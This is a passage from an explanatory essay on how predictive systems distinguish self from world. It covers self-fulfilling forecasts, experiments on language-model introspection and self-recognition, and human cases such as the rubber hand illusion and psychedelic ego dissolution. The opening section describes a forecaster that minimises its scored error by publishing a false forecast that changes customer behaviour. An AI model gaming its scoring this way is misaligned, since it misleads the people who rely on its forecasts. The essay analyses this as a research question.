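If engineers keep retraining the forecaster on what happens after it publishes, its forecasts go from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, halving the gap to 0.4 each time. After ten rounds the forecast is 0.3996. The forecaster only has to copy the latest frequency of bank runs each time. It needs no variable for its own forecast or for how customers respond. Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this works whenever a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability. They also show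 that gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, can reach the same point if each update treats the outcome as given.

The result is different if the forecaster is also rewarded for reducing its error by changing the world. If q is the actual probability, the average squared error is q − 2pq + p². Replacing q with 0.2 + 0.5p reduces this to 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest when p is 0. A forecast of 0 is false, since the actual probability is then 0.2, but it calms the customers, and a world with fewer bank runs is easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that under any scoring rule, even one where honest forecasts score best when forecasts have no influence, an inaccurate forecast will score best for some kinds of influence.

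Active inference leads to the same result if publishing counts as an action, because the forecaster reduces its error by changing what happens. But it can do this without representing its influence. If engineers train many forecasters and select the one with the lowest total error, they will keep a forecaster that always predicts 0 and discard the accurate one.

Lukas Finnveden and Maxwell traced their disagreement to this difference in training. They agreed that a system trained on fixed data will probably stay dualist. Finnveden added that if engineers score its forecasts against what happens afterwards, training will favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

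Training can also select between several self-fulfilling forecasts, which was the intern's worry. In a model by Vanessa Kosoy, outcome A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and outcome B always happens when it predicts B. The machine predicts each outcome as often as it expects that outcome, and it assumes that its predictions have no effect. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A happens in 49.5% of cases, so after retraining it predicts A slightly less often. After 100 rounds of retraining it predicts A only 18% of the time, and eventually it almost always predicts B. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes two predictors with no knowledge of themselves that reach a fixed point by learning about each other's forecasts.

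All these routes take many rounds of similar questions. If the forecaster had to be right the first time about a new bank, whose customers react differently, it couldn't wait for the frequencies to settle. It would need to know how those customers respond to a forecast, and to take into account that the forecast they read will be its own. This is close to the fourth meaning of a self/world distinction, a model of oneself as a predictor. Prediction therefore favours such a model when a system's outputs affect what it has to predict *and* the effects vary too much for it to learn each answer by repetition.

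### What language models could know about themselves

The first stage of training a language model resembles Byrnes's proposal, because the model learns to predict text it can't change. It can still learn facts about language models from that text, including how people expect such models to talk about themselves. Developers then train it further, usually to play a helpful character called the Assistant, and may teach it more about itself. The model might also have some access to its own internal states.

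In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey sets conditions for calling a model's self-report introspective. The report has to be accurate and has to change if the internal state changes. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may not meet the second condition, because it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The model also can't have inferred its state by reading its own earlier output. Lastly, it has to represent the state as its own. It has to register that it is having a thought about love, for example, and not just have an impulse to say "love". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

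In *Looking Inward* (2024), an influential early study, Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. It did better than a stronger model trained on the same records of that behaviour, which suggested that the first model had information about itself that wasn't in the records. However, they had trained it specifically to predict itself, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from predicting text. Betley and colleagues later trained models to have particular tendencies, such as taking risks, and found that the models could describe these tendencies without having been told about them.

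### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey tested introspection by changing a model's internal states directly. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity when asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, but base models, which are trained only to predict text, did no better than chance.

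*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows when this ability appears. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that didn't. After further training, these rates were 10.8% and 0% at one of the same injection strengths. Training on example answers did not produce the ability in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. It appeared only with preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Preference data from any single subject area produced some of the ability, so the model didn't need examples of introspection.

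The circuit behind this ability could be fairly simple. Some features in the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off later features that normally produce the answer "no". Such a circuit can detect that something is wrong without representing whose state is disturbed, much as a beetle can sense a bent leg without labelling the leg as its own.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect an anomaly without identifying it, and then guess the concept.

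They also asked whether a *different* model had received an injection. At many layers, the disturbed model answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its answers there are no evidence of a self-variable. At some layers it answered "yes" more often about itself, which is better evidence. But at one of these layers, with a high injection strength, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands.

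Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that when open models denied an injection, the probabilities they assigned to possible answers still showed signs that they had registered it. It also cites a criticism that matters for the self/world distinction, which is that models that detect injections can't reliably tell them from matched changes to their input text. But when Lindsey injected a word while models read an unrelated sentence, they could both name the word and copy out the sentence well above chance. This suggests that models have a limited ability to separate their internal states from their input, though the injection test alone doesn't show it.

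### Recognising the Assistant

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before that answer. A state that changes whether the model says it meant a word is a good candidate for a self-variable.

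It is less clear what the model recognises as itself. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones, but its probability for summaries by its base version was about as high as for its own. When G. had the same network write in character, the probability was 0.89 for summaries it wrote as a librarian and 0.05 for those it wrote as a pirate.

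One network wrote all the summaries in character, so the model was recognising text that the Assistant might have written rather than simply tracking which network had produced it. G. found that the model was less likely to identify a character's text as its own when the Assistant's uncertainty while reading it was much higher than the character's (a correlation of −0.81 across 22 characters). Low uncertainty alone wasn't enough, because the model did not identify famous passages it had memorised as its own.

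The table combines the injection results for Gemma with G. and Lindsey's results for Llama-3.1-70B, which are based on the model's uncertainty about the next word rather than its reports.

| Measure | Trained only to predict text | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injected concept more often when there is one | No | Yes, though it misses most |
| Is less uncertain when reading its own text than other models' text | No | Yes |
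| Settles on a topic before starting an open-ended answer | Much less often | Usually |
| Represents how surprising each new word is | Yes | Yes |

The injection result for the base model is weak evidence by itself, because a base model continues a transcript with likely text, and "yes, I detect a thought" may be likely only because it suits the story. The uncertainty measurements don't have this problem, and they don't show self-recognition in the base model either.

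The base model represents how surprising each word is, given its own earlier predictions. It would therefore be hard to keep all information about the model's processing out of its world-model, which is what Byrnes wanted to do. But the signal could represent only that the text is unusual, not that the model itself predicted it badly.

The two kinds of further training that produced self-recognition in OLMo-3 didn't require the model to learn from its own outputs, so exposure to the effects of its own words can't be the whole explanation. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the Assistant's words may make the model more confident in that role, and that this confidence then builds on itself. Training with rewards, which does use the model's own outputs, strengthened the recognition further.

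### A loosely closed loop

Kulveit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models are predictors whose action loop is only loosely closed. A model's words affect the world, but the model seldom has to predict those effects during training. When people use the model, each word it produces immediately becomes part of its input, but by then it has normally stopped learning. Over a longer period, people publish text that models have written or influenced, and developers train new models on it.

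The slow version of the loop resembles retraining the bank forecaster on records changed by its earlier forecasts. If models' descriptions of AI influence how people write about AI, later models could become better at predicting that writing without representing how the writing came about. A new model might also learn that older models had influenced the text, but it would still have to infer that its own output could have the same effect.

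## What bodily illusions and ego dissolution show about the self-model

A language model can write about itself whether or not anything in it represents the model. People, by contrast, sometimes report that they had no self at all after taking certain drugs or during deep meditation, although their brains were evidently still making sense of what they saw and heard. Milder experiments shift only the felt boundary of the body, by making someone feel that a rubber hand is theirs. If a predictive system can keep working with its self/world boundary in the wrong place, or with no boundary, then it can do without at least one of the five kinds of distinction, though it is hard to find out which one it has lost.

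### The rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998, a person's real hand is hidden and a rubber one is in view. An experimenter strokes both with brushes. When the strokes coincide, many people say they feel the touch where they see the brush, and the rubber hand seems to be their own. The effect is weaker when the strokes are out of step.

Predictive processing explains this as a choice between two hypotheses: either the touch I see and the touch I feel have one cause, in which case the hand in view is mine, or they have separate causes. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a single cause. If there is one cause, the strokes I see and feel match nine times in ten, and if there are two, they match three times in ten. Each match triples the odds in favour of one cause, so ten matches multiply them by about 59,000, to roughly 59 to 1 in favour.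 Each mismatch divides the odds by seven, so strokes that are out of step soon rule out a single cause.

The winning hypothesis also affects where the hidden hand seems to be. If the rubber hand is 15 cm away and vision is four times as precise as the signals from muscles and joints, the best single estimate is 12 cm towards the rubber hand. People pointing to their hidden hand err in that direction, but usually by much less, perhaps because their brains give some weight to both hypotheses.

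Participants don't conclude that they have three arms, because once the brain has resolved the conflict at a low level, little error remains to change its more general beliefs about the body. The illusion therefore changes only one part of the self-model. The physical boundary does not move, and the self-variable is hardly involved because the participant isn't doing anything.

Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and colleagues (2013) tested whether signals from inside the body can also move the boundary. Participants wore a headset that showed them a virtual hand flushing red and fading, either in time with their own heartbeat or out of time with it. When the hand pulsed in time, they reported more ownership of it, and their estimates of their real hand's position shifted further towards it. The effects were related to how well people could sense their own heartbeat. This fits Seth's view that the bodily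 self depends on interoceptive inference. A heartbeat should be good evidence that a hand is one's own, since a stranger's hand would not normally pulse in time with it.

### Is it only suggestion?

Participants in a rubber hand experiment can probably guess from the synchronised brushstrokes what the experimenter hopes to hear. Peter Lush and colleagues (2020), a group that included Seth, argued that many people unknowingly produce the experience they think the situation calls for. They measured how strongly 353 people responded to hypnotic suggestions, such as being told that their arm was getting heavy. The more suggestible participants also reported a stronger rubber hand illusion.

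Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) replied that suggestible people also gave higher ratings when the strokes were asynchronous, so suggestibility doesn't explain why synchrony matters. Slater and Ehrsson (2022) reanalysed the data from the 353 participants and found that, at every level of suggestibility, synchronous strokes produced a stronger illusion and a larger shift in the felt position of the hand. The timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors, and participants' stated expectations added almost nothing.

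Lush and colleagues object that out-of-step strokes are not a neutral comparison. People who have only read about the procedure expect synchronous strokes to work better, and they can guess which way their pointing should shift. The heartbeat experiment has a similar problem. People who sense their heartbeat well should show a larger effect if the brain uses interoceptive signals, but they can also more easily work out which condition they are in.

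The reanalysis makes it unlikely that suggestion explains the whole illusion. However, a high rating for "the hand felt like mine" probably reflects both the strokes and the person's suggestibility, and the two sides still disagree about how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the two by convincing half of the participants that *out-of-step* strokes cause the illusion. If synchronous strokes still worked better in that group, expectation could not explain the difference.

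The rubber hand illusion is weaker support for predictive processing than the theory's defenders often assume. An expectation is a kind of prior, so the theory can accommodate the illusion whether it comes from matching strokes or from suggestion. But in either case, the sense of owning a hand can change while the rest of the system works normally.

### A model that doesn't seem like one

The rubber hand illusion persists even when people know that the hand is made of rubber. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger explains this with an account that Limanowski and Friston (2018) restate in terms of precision in *‘Seeing the Dark’*. Metzinger calls a mental representation transparent if we experience what it represents without noticing that it is a representation, much as we look through a clean window without seeing the glass. It is opaque if we can attend to the process that constructs it. Ordinary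 dreams are transparent, but a lucid dream, in which the dreamer realises that they are dreaming, is at least partly opaque.

On Metzinger's theory, we feel that we *are* someone because our self-model is transparent. The brain represents a body looking out at the world from here, and because we can't experience this model as a representation, we identify with its content. Learning the theory doesn't change this, because transparency depends on what attention can reach, not on what we believe.

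Limanowski and Friston propose that attending to a representation means predicting the precision of lower-level prediction errors. A person who notices an odd patch of light can treat the visual evidence as doubtful, move their eyes, and find that the patch moves too. The patch then seems to be an afterimage produced by their own visual system. Checking in this way takes effort, so transparency is the normal state.

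They also argue that beliefs about what one is doing can never become opaque. To select an action, the brain has to predict how precise its sensory consequences will be. When we move our eyes, for example, the brain has to keep suppressing the blur until the movement ends. If attending to something means adjusting its precision, then attending to the selection of an action would require a further selection, which would require another, and so on. The chain has to stop somewhere, so some belief about "what I am doing" always goes unexamined.

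The argument seems to prove less than they claim. It shows that at any moment *some* selection escapes attention, but a different one could escape each time. I can decide to count my breaths and then attend to how I made that decision, without examining my choice to attend to it. The same limit leaves every self-model incomplete, but it doesn't prevent me from examining any particular belief about myself.

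Transparency helps to distinguish two experiences that people often describe in similar words. Depersonalisation can reasonably be described as the self-model becoming opaque, so that the person still has it but no longer feels that they are what it represents. Several philosophers think that in ego dissolution the brain instead stops producing some of the self-model.

### What weakens in ego dissolution

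Ego dissolution is a usually temporary loss of the sense of being a self separate from the world. High doses of psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin can cause it. In *Dissolving the self*, Deane (2020) starts from a view close to Seth's and Friston's, that the self-model tracks how well a creature can control its own condition over many timescales. For example, a person in pain wants to change something now, while someone unhappy in their city may plan to move next year. Psychedelics are thought to reduce the precision of the higher levels of the hierarchy, which hold the long-term expectations.

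Under the update rule from the first section, if a high-level prior is nine times as precise as the errors that reach it, each error moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the observation. With that weighting held constant, an observation takes about seven steps to lose half its influence. If the drug makes the prior only as precise as the errors, each error moves the estimate halfway, and an observation loses half its influence in a single step. A level that used to track slow regularities now follows the most recent observations, so it can no longer support predictions about the distant future. Deane calls this a collapse of temporal thickness and thinks the self-model collapses with it.

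The drug also leaves predictions about immediate actions with too little precision. They then fail to cancel the results of the person's own movements and thoughts, which seem to come from outside, as in the comparator account of schizophrenia. Deane argues that when this happens throughout the brain, the system stops inferring that it is an agent that controls what it senses. If so, ego dissolution damages action-sensitive prediction and the self-variable as well as felt selfhood.

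Some evidence suggests that psychedelics weaken priors. Under psilocybin, people's brains fill in less of an illusory triangle that most of us see between suitably placed shapes, and LSD reduces the brain's response to an unexpected tone. But these experiments concern shapes and sounds, and a drug could weaken visual priors without affecting the self-model. The idea of a collapse in temporal thickness also has a difficulty. Friston links consciousness to how far a model extends into the future, so losing that depth should make experience dimmer and harder to remember, yet people often describe ego dissolution as extremely vivid.

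In *Self unbound*, Letheby and Gerrans (2017) think the self-model's function is to bind information together. To see a green circle and a blue square, the brain must bind each colour to the right shape, and when binding fails, people may see a blue circle and a green square. Letheby and Gerrans argue that the brain similarly predicts its bodily feelings, thoughts and memories by attributing them all to one lasting thing. There is evidence that this attribution is useful. People remember more of the words they have related to themselves, and they recognise their own face faster than a friend's, even when the faces are upside down.

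On this account, psychedelics unbind experiences from the self. *A unified model of ketamine’s dissociative and psychedelic properties* restates the idea as a loss of precision in the high-level priors that assign many kinds of stimuli to a single entity. The person still perceives the world and their body, but feelings and goals no longer seem to belong to anyone. Letheby and Gerrans conclude that the self, understood as a lasting entity, never existed. Hohwy and Michael could reply that they identify the self with a set of changing causes, so disrupting the belief in an unchanging entity does not refute their view.

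Millière (2017), in *Looking for the Self*, traces ego dissolution to a lower level of processing, where the brain combines sight, touch, balance and signals from inside the body. These signals normally give people a sense of where they are, and Millière suggests that the sense of a boundary with the world depends on this. A sense of having a body doesn't seem to be essential, because people sometimes dream that they are a point in space with no body and still feel like someone. But if the signals no longer indicate a consistent location, people may lose the sense of being anywhere. Millière describes a disruption of the whole exchange between predictions and sensory signals, without attributing it to a single change in precision.

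The accounts could all be partly right, since different drugs may produce similar reports in different ways. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that also causes ego dissolution, acts on different receptors from LSD, and Deane limits the precision account to the classic psychedelics. Millière cites evidence that ketamine makes people more susceptible to the rubber hand illusion, as expected if it weakens the prior that only their real hand is theirs. But the drug might also make people more suggestible, which could explain the same result.

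### How much the reports can tell us

The most extreme reports come from people who have taken the drug 5-MeO-DMT. Letheby and Millière have both used these reports as evidence that a person can be conscious without any self-consciousness. Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, examined 411 of them, nearly all from a public website. Just over half (223) described some form of ego dissolution.

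| Change described | Share of the 411 reports |
|---|---|
| Lost track of their place in space or time | 15.6% |
| Lost ownership or control of the body | 9.5% |
| Stopped thinking of themselves as themselves | 5.6% |
| Lost ownership or control of their thoughts | 2.2% |
| Had an enhanced or expanded sense of self | 12.9% |
| Had only a "radically minimal" self-consciousness | 16.8% |

The percentages are a poor guide to how often these experiences occur. The writers chose to post their stories, about a quarter of the reports in the original collection also involved other drugs, and someone who lost the sense of their body may not have mentioned it. The last row also reflects Day and Zahavi's interpretation, since other philosophers might classify the same descriptions as a total loss of self.

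Day and Zahavi's objections to the evidence are more important. People who wrote accounts of ego dissolution almost never explained what they meant by "self" or "ego", and many said they couldn't describe, understand or properly remember what had happened. Day and Zahavi point out that Letheby and Millière both left out the passage in which the journalist Michael Pollan, who wrote one of the best-known accounts, admits to groping for metaphors. Standard questionnaires don't solve the problem, because they ask people whether their "ego" dissolved without defining the word.

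Day and Zahavi also note that the reports are full of terror and bliss, which seem to require someone for whom things are going badly or well. Deane (2021) similarly argues in *Consciousness in active inference* that the system still evaluates how well it is doing during ego dissolution, and considers this evaluation the most basic form of subjectivity. But feeling terror is different from representing oneself as terrified. On Seth's view, the bare feeling of being alive is more basic than any explicit self-model, so strong emotion could survive the loss of a self-variable. Deane accepts that the experience may well be selfless on a stricter definition of self-consciousness.

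Part of the disagreement is about words. According to Day and Zahavi, Millière now accepts that every conscious state is given to its subject in a minimal way, but prefers not to call this self-consciousness. Letheby denies that even this minimal feature is always present, which is a disagreement about experience itself.

Remembering an episode of ego dissolution as one's own doesn't show that a self was present during it, though people sometimes argue that it does. A person can recall experiences from only one brain, so a memory doesn't need to specify whose it is. The memory might contain no self, and the person could attribute it to themselves later.

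### Losing the feeling and keeping the rest

During ego dissolution, people still see colours and hear music, but they often lie still. Deane quotes one person who could perceive their surroundings but no longer translated what they perceived into needs or actions. A brain in this state has less use for a self-variable, since there are few actions to attribute to anyone. Hohwy and Michael's argument concerns agents that keep their errors low over the long run, which is harder than doing so for a few minutes, so a brief loss of the self/world boundary would not refute it.

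Flow provides a better test, because people in flow act exceptionally well. A climber or pianist absorbed in a difficult task may say afterwards that they forgot themselves. Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, propose that the brain gives high precision to the expected results of each movement and to beliefs about what comes next, which leaves no room for imagining other futures or thinking about oneself. The climber therefore loses the self as an object of thought but keeps a bodily awareness of being the one who climbs. If this is right, explicit self-reflection can disappear while action-sensitive prediction is at its best. It also means that people can report losing themselves when their predictions about action are precise and, on Deane's account, when they are imprecise.

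People with depersonalisation feel unreal and detached from their thoughts and body, as if they were watching a stranger. They normally know that the hand they see is theirs and that they moved it, and they can hold a job and drive a car. Their self-variable seems to work, but the feeling that usually accompanies it is gone. Limanowski and Friston suggest that the precision of these people's sensory evidence differs from what the brain expects, which makes a normally transparent model opaque. Other researchers suspect that the cause is abnormal predictions about the inside of the body.

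Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, contrast depersonalisation, which can be terrifying, with the selfless states that meditators seek. The difference may lie partly in control, since someone with depersonalisation has not chosen the change and can't reverse it. On Deane's account, an itch gives high precision to the plan of scratching. A meditator who repeatedly returns attention to the breath learns to withdraw that precision, and so gains control over what prompts a response. The meditator's self may seem less solid while their model of their own attention improves, which would bring them closer to having a self in the fourth sense, a model of oneself as a predictor.

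Organisms encode what they perceive relative to their own bodies without being conscious of doing so, and *For-me-ness* (2026) argues that this encoding explains much of what philosophers have attributed to a felt quality of "mineness". A brain could therefore keep using a self-variable after the feeling of being someone had faded.

### Measurements that would tell them apart

No single questionnaire can separate felt selfhood from the self-variable, but researchers could measure both during the same drug session. Moderate doses would work best, since people at the peak of a strong dose may be unable to follow instructions.

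Action-sensitive prediction is the easiest to test. The brain normally responds less to a tone that a person triggers by pressing a button than to the same tone from a recording. The force-matching task measures a similar reduction in how strongly people feel forces they produce themselves. On Deane's account, both effects should shrink as the ego dissolves. If they stay the same in people who report having no self/world boundary, the loss of that boundary must come from something other than a change in action-sensitive prediction.

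Experimenters could test the self-variable by showing participants two equally predictable cursors, one following the participant's own hand and the other following a recording of someone else's. After both disappeared, the participant would have to do something that depended on which one they had controlled, such as choosing the box it had entered. Someone who did this well while reporting no self would have kept the self-variable but lost the feeling of being a self. Experimenters should collect the reports within seconds and ask separately about body, location, thoughts and control.

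Further tests could distinguish the theories. Letheby and Gerrans's account predicts that people will no longer remember words they have related to themselves better than other words. On Millière's account, the change should appear in the space immediately around the body, where a nearby sound speeds up our response to a touch. Millière proposes measuring whether drugs alter how far this space extends, whether they change illusions that move a person's felt location to a virtual body, and whether cutting off sensory input makes ego dissolution more likely. Researchers should also measure suggestibility beforehand, because people who take a psychedelic usually know that it is supposed to dissolve the self.
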